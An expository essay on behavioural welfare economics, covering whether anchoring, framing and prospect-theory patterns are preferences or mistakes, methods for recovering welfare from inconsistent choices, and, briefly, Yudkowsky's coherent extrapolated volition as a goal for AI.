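If people construct preferences, an irrelevant number might influence the result. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. They had a chance of actually buying a product at a price they accepted.

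Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16.09. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

A suggested price can influence people's valuations even when they know exactly what they are valuing. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise and then stated how much they would have to receive to hear it again for various lengths of time. Before stating an amount, some considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others an offer of 50 cents. Those offered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, while those offered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents.

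A later paper by the same researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, uses the wine prices to argue that one person could value the same item at $10 or at $30, depending on chance events. The data don't establish this, because each fifth of the class contained about 11 students, and a few who changed their prices greatly could have produced the difference between the averages.

The effect has also been weaker in later studies. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried the procedure in 2012 and found very little anchoring with ordinary goods and none with gambles. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis of anchoring in prices, by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides, did find a moderate average effect. Arbitrary numbers can probably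 influence what people will pay, but the threefold differences in the original classroom experiment are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### Why invariance matters more than attitudes to risk

An observer can allow for an unusual attitude to risk if they know the person's decision weights, because each gamble still has one value.

Framing effects can mean that a person's choices do not reveal a single value for each outcome. Someone who makes the majority choice in both versions of the disease problem ranks the same programmes in opposite orders, so, as with the two medical leaflets, no function of the outcomes alone fits their choices. A function that also depended on the wording might predict every choice correctly, but it would contain both rankings, and the choices would not show which of them, if either, the person would stand by. More data of the same kind would only make both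 rankings more precise. An economist judging welfare, or an AI developer whose annotators respond to wording, would need a further rule for handling conflicting frames.

One way to resolve a contradiction is to show the person both versions and ask which answer they prefer. This works for the two gambles, where people accept the better combination as soon as they see it. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was much less clear which answer to give up in the disease problem. In 1984 they reported that people who had contradicted themselves were typically puzzled. Even after rereading both versions, they still wanted to avoid the risk when the question was about saving lives and take it when the question was about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent.

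Some choices still reveal a preference. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people may have a range of acceptable prices for a product rather than one exact value. In their example, a shopper's range for an ordinary bottle of wine is $5 to $30. She will buy it at $4 and refuse it at $31, whatever number she has just seen, so an observer can safely infer a preference from either decision. If she agrees to pay $25, the observer learns that the price was not above her range, but she might have refused if she had been asked a different question beforehand.

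## Whether the patterns are mistakes or preferences

Suppose Ruth and Carol each turn down a coin toss that would win them $15 or lose them $10. Ruth has thought about it, and losing $10 would bother her twice as much as winning $10 would please her. Carol would happily take a bet that gains her $2.50 on average, but she hasn't noticed that this one does. A good adviser would leave Ruth alone and do the sum for Carol. An adviser who sees only their choices can't tell them apart, because both refusals fit a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.5 or more.

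Most of the patterns Kahneman and Tversky found in people's choices between gambles may either reflect rankings those people would stand by or be mistakes that make their choices depart from those rankings.

### Arguments for taste and for error

If a loss really hurts more than an equal gain pleases, avoiding losses is as sensible as avoiding any other pain. Regret can justify a liking for certainty in a similar way. Someone who gives up a sure 3,000 for an 80% chance of 4,000, and then wins nothing, will regret giving up the 3,000. Someone who picks a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, and then wins nothing, has less to regret because they would probably have won nothing anyway. If regret counts as part of the outcome, the majority choices in those two problems no longer contradict each other.

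A person who avoids a loss is acting on a prediction of how it will feel, and may be mistaken. Deborah Kermer and colleagues reported in 2006 that people expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains, but the losses hurt less than they had expected. Defending choices by counting feelings as part of the outcomes also creates a problem, because adding enough feelings makes any choice rational, and the theory of rational choice then no longer rules anything out.

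Whether the patterns are mistakes or preferences is still an open question. Enke and Graeber (2026) point out in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* that neither economists nor psychologists agree on whether the common-ratio effect is a mistake.

### Gambles without the risk

If the patterns come from feelings about risk, they should disappear when the risk does. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by showing people sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the gamble version, the computer paid out the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

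In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and the 12 matching mirrors, in random order. For most tasks, they chose between the boxes and sure amounts that rose in one-dollar steps. To measure loss aversion, Oprea asked how large a possible win they would need to accept an even chance of losing $10, and asked the same for $15. In the mirror of the $10 bet, a person who requires a win of more than $16 is refusing a certain gain of (16 − 10) / 2 = $3.

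The gambles produced the usual fourfold pattern and estimates of λ between 1.5 and almost 2. The mirrors, which carried no risk, produced nearly the same results. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who departed further from expected value in one also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in gambles but not in mirrors. In a further experiment, changing how participants were asked for their valuations shifted those valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

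Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what the options are worth, and that welfare analysis should therefore not treat them as preferences. If that is right, an adviser should assume that most people who show these patterns are making mistakes.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

In the most damaging reply, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data and found that 75% of participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. The questions described 50 boxes with $16 and 50 empty ones, and asked for the chance of receiving various amounts. For the mirror, the right answer was a 100% chance of $8. The other 25% of participants largely valued mirrors at their expected value and gambles as prospect theory predicts.

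Uri Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of the participants put a higher value on a 10% chance of $25 than on a 90% chance, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Some of them probably thought the mirrors were gambles. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers on a list of prices resemble the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

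To see why, suppose four-fifths of people value everything at its expected value, and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50:

Average value of a 10% chance of $25: 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50

Average value of a 90% chance of $25: 0.8 × 22.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $20.50

The group seems to overvalue the small chance and undervalue the large one, although nobody in it has a taste for either. Random answers can't produce this pattern when people choose between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, because they only push the result towards an even split. George Wu ran an experiment with such choices, and according to Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were gambles, but not when they were mirrors.

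Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depended on using medians. Among participants who made no errors in the questions, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirrors and gambles remained strong. He also disputed what the errors meant. The questions were meant to teach the rules, and participants had to find the right answer before moving on. The error rate for mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 12% of all errors were both made on the last question and consistent with mistaking a mirror for a gamble. People who made more errors also showed stronger patterns in both gambles and mirrors. This suggests low effort, since mistaking mirrors for gambles would change only how they valued mirrors.

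In *"Complexity" 2* (2025), Simonsohn defended the medians. He drew 150 new samples from the data for each option, and for most mirrors the median was the same every time. Means can be far from what people do. For example, only about 3% of the participants who made no errors valued the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 at close to the group's mean.

Both sides describe the same participants. The typical participant who understood the rules priced mirrors correctly, and a minority made errors. Oprea reports that about three-quarters of all errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence for a common shortcut than it seems. If the correct price is $2.50, a number picked at random between $0 and $25 has a 90% chance of being too high, so random errors would also mostly be in that direction.

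In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea argues that the mirrors are meant to measure what Simonsohn calls measurement error. If people guess when an option is hard to value, they will also guess when valuing gambles, and their guesses will look like attitudes to risk. This is a fair point about experiments that ask for valuations. It is harder to extend to the original problems, in which people chose between two options, because guessing alone can't produce the majorities that Kahneman and Tversky found.

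### Wakker's objection

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), the economist Peter Wakker accepts that mirrors can produce these patterns but disputes what Oprea infers from this. He argues that a pattern can be a feature of choices about risk even if it also appears elsewhere. Kahneman and Tversky never confined their principles to gambles. They based the value function on perception, where people also respond to changes from a reference level, such as changes in brightness or temperature.

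Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that matters for a person's welfare, while most economists use it for the ranking shown in choices. The claim that the patterns are not true risk preferences is false in the economists' sense, since people do choose that way. It may be true in Oprea's sense, but it isn't new, since Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

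This removes the supposed conflict between complexity and prospect theory, since complexity may be part of why prospect theory works. It doesn't help the adviser much, though. Wakker and Oprea both think the patterns are largely irrational. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but that isn't evidence that this view is right about any particular person.

### Three tests for improvable choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of detecting improvable choices. They call a choice improvable if an adviser who had the same information as the person choosing, knew that person's aims and could calculate perfectly would have chosen differently for them. Their experiments covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

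In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's expected value in about half of the tasks and a dollar below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would take it about half the time. Other tasks cut the probabilities in both options to a fifth of their original values, and the resulting fall in the share choosing the safer option measured the common-ratio effect. In risk-free versions, a formula such as 0.8 × $30 gave the exact payment.

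The tests worked as follows:

- Misunderstanding: participants filled in a table with the chance and the payment for each possible result. A wrong entry marks the choice as improvable.
- Low confidence: participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. A rating below 50 marks the choice as improvable.
- Matching patterns: if a pattern also appears in the risk-free tasks, where it can only be an error, the test treats it as an error in gambles too. Oprea's argument from mirrors has this form.

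| Choices | Share choosing the safe option | Common-ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Gambles, table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Gambles, confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Gambles, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| All gambles, for matching | 76% | 17 points |
| Risk-free tasks, for matching | 64% | 14 points |

People who understood the gambles were more cautious than those who didn't, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution. An adviser who relied on confidence would ask the people who took the risk to reconsider, while one who relied on matching patterns would ask the people who played safe.

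Bernheim and colleagues then examined why. The misunderstanding test was the most trustworthy, but it missed many mistakes. In the risk-free tasks, people who had filled in the table correctly only had to pick the larger of two numbers, yet they made about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some may have distrusted their arithmetic and picked the option that needed none. Gambles leave more room for errors that a table can't reveal.

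To find out what low confidence meant, the researchers asked another 600 people why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the choices between gambles, a leading reason was that the chosen option might not pay off. A person can be aware of that risk without suspecting a mistake. Reasons that suggested a mistake, such as using a doubtful shortcut, came top for only 22% of these choices.

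Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that gave most weight to not knowing the payoff, the person then said that this made them unsure which option they preferred. So people seem to have understood the question about confidence. But someone can be unsure what they prefer without having chosen wrongly, and Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake. They say they never proposed it as a general test.

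The matching test had a simpler problem. Participants described 12% of the risk-free tasks as if they involved risk. In those tasks they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the tasks they recognised as risk-free. Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version closer to Oprea's, with identical pictures for both kinds of task. When they added a prominent reminder that no risk was involved, the share choosing the "safe" option in the risk-free tasks fell from 60% to 53%. In the real gambles it fell only from 78% to 76%.

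This version also let them check Oprea's suggestion that errors in the comprehension questions reflect low effort. If so, careful participants should show weaker patterns in gambles. But participants with no errors chose the safe option slightly more often, 81% of the time against 75% for the others. Oprea's own data had shown a small difference in the other direction. People also said they approached the two kinds of task differently. In one experiment, 82% reported doing calculations for the risk-free tasks and only 48% for the gambles.

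These results considerably weaken the case that caution over small gambles is a mistake, but they don't establish that it is a preference. The three tests can only give reasons to disregard a choice, and a choice that passes them all may still contain an error that none of them detects. The experiments also didn't cover framing effects or bets with possible losses, so they provide little evidence about Ruth and Carol's coin toss.

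### Showing people the rule they broke

Another approach is to explain the rule to people and ask whether they want to follow it. Slovic and Tversky tried this in 1974 with Allais's problem, in which many people violate the independence rule. They gave students written arguments for and against the rule and let them choose again. Most of those who had broken it stood by their choices.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms in 2022. They first asked people, with money at stake, which of several rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between gambles and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had picked. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and changed their choices to fit them.

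The difference in method may explain part of the difference in results. Slovic and Tversky's students read arguments for and against the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed themselves to a rule when they learned that they had broken it, and people like to appear consistent. Whichever procedure an adviser uses, the way of asking may influence the revised choice too.

Whether a pattern is a mistake also depends on which rule it breaks. Once people could see the consequences, they rejected the worse combination of two gambles and mostly gave up their preference reversals. Independence has never had that kind of support. An adviser therefore has good grounds for correcting a choice that leaves a person with less money whatever happens, but much weaker grounds for correcting one that only breaks independence.

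People may keep breaking a rule that they accept. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) report that people kept choosing dominated gambles after training. Hardly anyone would defend such a choice, so the more likely explanation is that they still didn't notice the dominance. To learn whether someone endorses a violation, an adviser has to make sure the person can see it.

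### When a shortcut is worth taking

Besides taste and error, a pattern may reflect the time and effort that thinking takes. When these are taken into account, a rough method can be the best one available. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this behaviour resource-rational. If working out the value of a bet would improve Carol's choice by 20 cents on average, and she would pay 50 cents to avoid the effort, she is right not to work it out.

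The fourfold pattern could arise in this way. Suppose a person forms a quick impression of what a gamble is worth. The impression is right on average but imprecise, so she combines it with what she knows about gambles of this sort:

estimate = k × impression + (1 − k) × typical value

k = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the values of such gambles, and N is the variance of the errors in her impressions. The noisier her impressions, the more she should rely on the typical value. If V is four times N, k is 0.8. With a typical value of $12.50, her average estimate is $4.50 for a 10% chance of $25 and $20.50 for a 90% chance.

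These averages are the same as in the group where one person in five answered at random, but the explanation is different. Here everyone is making the best estimate they can from an imprecise impression. The medians would differ, because the median person in the careless group values the 10% chance at exactly $2.50. This is one reason the argument over means and medians mattered.

Enke and Graeber favour the view that the anomalies reflect people's imperfect information about what they want or what an option is worth. They give the example of someone who is unsure how much risk she is comfortable with. She makes the best choice she can given that doubt, and nobody with the same information could choose better for her.

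Bernheim and colleagues also allow for good shortcuts, so they speak of improvable choices rather than mistakes. A shortcut may be the best a person can do alone, but an adviser may improve on it if he calculates easily or can do the work once for thousands of clients. The person isn't irrational, but her choice is a poor guide to what she would pick if thinking took no effort.

The weakness of this view is that almost any choice is optimal if thinking takes enough effort, so the explanation is informative only when researchers can measure that effort separately. Treating two decisions separately usually does no harm, so Tversky and Kahneman's students may have been following a sensible habit when they chose the combination that was $10 worse. The explanation is less convincing for the preference reversals that persisted after repeated questioning.

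### Deciding under doubt

Sometimes an adviser has to act without knowing whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. Suppose a client has refused the coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10, and the adviser can accept it for her but can't discuss it with her. If she is like Carol, accepting is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = $2.50 to her. If she is like Ruth, with a λ of 2, it is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −$2.50. The adviser should accept the bet only if the client is more likely to be like Carol than like Ruth.

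That threshold ignores any harm in overruling a person's own decision. Bernheim and colleagues think such interference requires a high standard of proof, so they worry more about tests that classify sound choices as mistakes than about tests that miss bad ones. The problem is much easier if the adviser can tell the client that the bet gains $2.50 on average and let her choose again.

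## Recovering a person's preferences from inconsistent choices

An adviser can explain a bet to a client and let her choose again. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't do that, nor can an economist comparing pension policies that will affect millions of people, so both have to work from past choices, some of which conflict. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, report that there is no consensus on how to do this, and argue that theorists should be explicit about the values behind their method. Some methods use only the choices that agree, others are meant to correct the ones that conflict, and a few are attempts to find a standard that doesn't depend on consistent choices.

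### Using only the choices that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed the most cautious method, which appeared in its final form in 2009. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available:

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every X that contains both x and y and every frame d

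Here x P* y means that x ranks above y, and X is the set of options on offer. The frame d is any circumstance, such as the wording or order of the options, that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. The set C(X, d) contains the options the person is willing to choose from X in that frame.

Suppose a patient could be treated with surgery, radiotherapy or a drug. One leaflet gives the survival rates for the treatments and another gives the matching death rates. The table shows what the patient would choose.

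| Treatments on offer | Survival leaflet | Death-rate leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiotherapy | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
| Surgery or the drug | Surgery | Surgery |
| Radiotherapy or the drug | Radiotherapy | Radiotherapy |
| All three | Surgery | Radiotherapy |

The patient never takes the drug when another treatment is available, so the rule ranks both surgery and radiotherapy above it. It doesn't rank surgery against radiotherapy, because the patient chooses surgery when given one leaflet and radiotherapy when given another. A doctor who followed the rule could eliminate the drug but couldn't choose between the other two treatments.

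Suppose the doctor learns that the patient read the death-rate leaflet without glasses and mistook a 10% death rate for 70%. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude the choices made with that leaflet, because the patient was wrong about what the options were. In the remaining column, the patient never chooses radiotherapy when surgery is available, so surgery ranks first.

Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right, so nobody would infer that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence that a frame is flawed can come from outside the choices, such as from an eye test or a few questions about what the person understood.

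The resulting ranking never contains a cycle, however erratic the choices are. If surgery ranked above radiotherapy, radiotherapy above the drug, and the drug above surgery, a patient offered all three could not choose any of them. But the patient has to choose one, so the cycle cannot exist. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices settles fewer comparisons than theirs.

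To apply the rule, someone has to decide which features belong to the option and which belong to the frame. If the wording were part of the option, surgery described by survival rates and surgery described by death rates would be two different treatments. The patient's choices would no longer conflict, but they would give the doctor no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when someone else makes the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so its colour is part of the option. The moment at which you would have chosen does not carry over to the planner's choice, so it is part of the frame.

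The rule often fails to rank the options in the hardest cases. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, for example, most people can understand both versions, so there is no obvious reason to exclude either. More evidence doesn't help, because observing a person in a new frame can remove a ranking but never add one between options that the rule already covers. A single careless choice can also remove a ranking.

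Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with resolving inconsistent choices by following whichever choice the person makes more often. There is no natural way to count frames, since anyone can invent more variants of the same wording, and a rare frame may explain the options best. Asking the person which of their choices should count doesn't resolve the inconsistency either, because their answer is another choice made in a particular frame.

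When frames affect choices only slightly, the rule leaves few preferences undetermined. For a shopper with a range of acceptable prices for a bottle of wine, it fails to determine a preference only when the price falls within that range.

### Reconstructing the choice without errors

Preference purification is an attempt to fill the remaining gaps by working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their book *Nudge*, which argues that policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

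In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to calculate a person's preferences from inconsistent choices. They considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the decision weights with the true probabilities and sets the loss-aversion coefficient λ to 1. This leaves an expected utility model, which the doctor uses to choose the treatment.

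The same correction applies to money. A person who follows the 1992 formulas values a 10% chance of $25 at $3.70. With the true probability in place of the decision weight, the gamble has a value of 0.10 × 25^0.88 ≈ 1.70, the same as about $1.83 for certain. An adviser who trusted the method would refuse to pay $3 for the gamble on this person's behalf, though the person would have paid it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, ask what error the calculation is supposed to correct. People in these experiments know the probabilities because the experimenter has told them. Their choices look like those of someone who follows expected utility theory with false beliefs, but that isn't evidence that they reasoned this way. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor may need to remove inconsistencies from the data to reach a decision,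 but they object to the claim that the resulting preferences were in the patient's mind all along. Bleichrodt and his co-authors had conceded that the existence of true underlying preferences was controversial, and defended their method as the best available when a decision has to be made from poor data.

The wider argument against purification uses one of Thaler and Sunstein's own examples, a cafeteria where the arrangement of the food affects what people choose. One customer, Joe, takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's real preference, so she needs to know what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly.

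Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that the fruit was better, he would have the willpower to take it. But there may be no fact about how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth to him, in which case even perfect reasoning couldn't settle the choice. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it, so his choice could depend on the display just as Joe's does.

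If this is right, correcting Joe's errors may not reveal a stable preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats people as if each had an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They know of no psychological theory that supports this picture. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, someone who picks an expensive electricity tariff when a cheaper one supplies the same electricity has almost certainly misread the prices. That choice can be checked against an objective ranking of the tariffs, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

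Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can conclude from these facts that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking clearly, without supposing that part of him has already worked this out.

In a response also titled *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues gave Joe more complicated values. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks that people shouldn't always be bound by their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he notices his waistline in the mirror. In the cafeteria, he is hungry and judges that this is a day for cake, and he would have regretted not bringing enough money to buy one. Hausman's argument works only if Joe's judgment in front of the mirror has more authority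 than his judgment in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgment reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

A later defence of purification relies on structural rationality, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together, and so avoids claims about mental processes. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are those of a consistent version of Joe who is otherwise as similar to him as possible. Joe is inconsistent if he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. Replacing his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit makes his attitudes consistent, so the purified Joe prefers fruit.

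This account avoids the inner agent, but it has difficulty producing a single answer. Joe would be just as consistent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy and ate the cake, which also changes only one attitude. The account's defender proposes breaking such ties with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. Since the proposal treats a person's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, it can reasonably draw on other evidence too. But the tiebreaker comes from the adviser's knowledge of people in general, so it may be of little use to someone who hopes to learn what Joe himself wants.

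### Measuring how outcomes feel

Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening. He proposed experienced utility as a standard that doesn't depend on choices. It is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in the eighteenth century. If the two kinds of utility differ, a person can choose consistently and still choose what makes them feel worse.

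To measure experienced utility, a researcher asks people to rate their pleasure or pain from moment to moment and adds up the ratings over time. Kahneman, Wakker and Rakesh Sarin set out the conditions for this in 1997. The sum makes sense only if, for instance, two minutes of pain rated 3 are as bad as one minute rated 6, and ratings on an ordinary ten-point scale may not meet that requirement.

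Kahneman and three colleagues showed in 1993 how far choices can depart from this standard. In one trial, 32 men held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The men recorded their discomfort throughout, and for most of them it eased during the extra 30 seconds but did not stop. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it added 30 seconds of discomfort to the same 60 seconds of pain.

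Kahneman's explanation was that people remember an episode by roughly averaging its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. With made-up ratings, suppose the pain is 8 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily to 4 over the last half-minute, where it averages 6:

Total pain in the short trial: 8 × 1 = 8

Total pain in the long trial: 8 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 11

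Remembered pain in the short trial: (8 + 8) / 2 = 8

Remembered pain in the long trial: (8 + 4) / 2 = 6

The long trial involves more pain but leaves a better memory, and people choose based on what they remember. An observer who inferred the men's preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted the extra 30 seconds of pain.

The same gap matters in medicine. In a trial of 682 patients published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman had doctors prolong some colonoscopies by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes. The extra time was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant and were slightly more likely to come back for another. The doctors had made these patients' experience worse, as measured by the sum of momentary ratings. But a patient who knew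 all this might be glad of a milder memory and an extra reason to return for a test that could save their life.

When people remember an experience differently from how it felt at the time, it is not obvious that the feelings at the time should always take priority. Kahneman asked people to imagine a holiday that would end with the loss of all their photographs and memories of it. Many would value such a holiday much less, even though it would feel the same at the time. People also care about things other than feelings. Someone who spends a hard year nursing a dying parent may stand by that choice without believing it made the year more pleasant. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman concluded that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want, and that both lived experience and people's own view of their lives have to count.

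Reports of happiness can depend on context too. As Infante and colleagues point out, people asked how satisfied they are with their lives give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. This is a stronger objection to surveys about life as a whole than to Kahneman's momentary ratings, which ask only about the present. But momentary ratings exist only for experiences someone has already had. The doctor with the unconscious patient would have to rely on other people's ratings of each treatment, and this patient might react differently.

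### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, wants economists to stop ranking outcomes on people's behalf. Under his opportunity criterion, a person becomes better off when they gain an option without losing any. His reason is that people have an interest in being able to satisfy whatever preferences they come to have, even if those preferences change with the context. He addresses this argument to citizens, who can agree to an arrangement that leaves each of them free to choose, without asking a planner to work out what they really want.

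If a cafeteria that sold only fruit starts selling cake as well, Joe has more opportunity, whichever he chooses. Moving the cake to the back of the counter doesn't change that, since he can still have it. The criterion can therefore be applied even if Joe's choices are inconsistent, but it doesn't help the director decide how to arrange the food.

The criterion also can't rank two sets of options when neither contains the other. If the cafeteria replaces the cake with soup, Joe gains one option and loses another. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, argues that many policies are like this, so the criterion often can't compare them. Counting the options would not solve this, because adding a tenth kind of cake and adding the first kind of fruit both increase the number by one, but the fruit makes more difference to most customers. That difference is hard to explain without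 mentioning what customers might want, whereas Sugden aims to define opportunity independently of their preferences.

A larger set of options can also make choosing harder. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper, loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. The larger display is an improvement by Sugden's criterion, since the shopper could still have taken the strawberry jam, but a shopper who wanted jam and left without it might not consider it one.

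In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) doubts that the failure of purification is a good enough reason to adopt Sugden's view, though she agrees that most versions of it fail. If the purified preferences are supposed to exist in the person's mind already, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement. That seems wrong for people who break the independence rule in Allais's problem, since they don't appear to suffer from weakness of will. If the purified preferences are only ones the person would have in other circumstances, they may not reflect what the person cares about now.

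Thoma proposes starting from more basic desires, such as wanting to be healthy and wanting to enjoy lunch. People combine these into a preference only when they have to choose, and the desires may be too vague to determine a single way of combining them. When Joe's choice changes with the display, he may have combined the same desires in two equally acceptable ways. If he chooses fruit over stale bread in every context, it is probably because fruit serves his desires better however he combines them.

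On this reading, Bernheim and Rangel's rule can be justified without an inner rational agent. The rule leaves cake and fruit unranked, which is accurate because Joe's desires don't settle the question. The reading also supports excluding the choices of someone who misread a leaflet, because those choices don't reflect how the treatments would serve that person's desires. Thoma admits that correcting people's choices of means is still paternalistic. Someone who defers to people even when they are wrong about what is good for them may see no reason to stop when they are wrong about how to get it.

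This seems the best account of why some conflicting choices should stay unresolved. It is less helpful to an observer who sees only the choices, because vague desires and undetected mistakes can produce the same conflict. The tests for improvable choices could identify some of the mistakes, but not all.

### What people would want on reflection

Purification removes errors from a particular choice. Theories of idealised preferences go further and concern what a person would want if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully, which could change their aims as well as their choices. Philosophers have long debated such theories. Fumagalli (2025) defends them in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* against several objections, including the objection about inner rational agents.

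The theories work well when actual and idealised preferences differ only because of a single false belief. Someone who refuses a vaccine only because of a false rumour would want it if they knew the truth. Larger changes can make the idealised person a poor guide. Thoma gives the example of someone who would have no wish to read or learn if they already knew everything in print, but that doesn't make reading worthless to them now. In his version of the theory, the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed person would want for their actual, uninformed self, which could well include reading.

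In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied a version of this idea to machines. He wanted a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people, and he worried that it could do great harm by doing what people asked for instead of what they meant. In his simplest example, a person wants a diamond and points to box A, but the diamond is in box B. The person chooses box A but, in a clear sense, wants box B.

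Yudkowsky extended this from a single fact to a person's whole outlook, and from one person to humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would predict how people's wishes would develop under these conditions and act where the predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky expected some predictions to be unclear. He called it "spread" when the result would depend on chance or be impossible to predict, and "muddle" when a person's wishes would contradict each other. The AI was supposed to be more reluctant to act in either case.

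The proposal resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, applied to imagined people instead of observed choices. Like that rule, its usefulness depends on how often different routes, here routes of reflection, lead to the same view. People who reflect in a different order, or hear the same arguments from different teachers, may end up with different views even if none makes a mistake. If these people seldom agree, the AI will have little to act on. If the AI follows only one route, it needs a reason for choosing that one.

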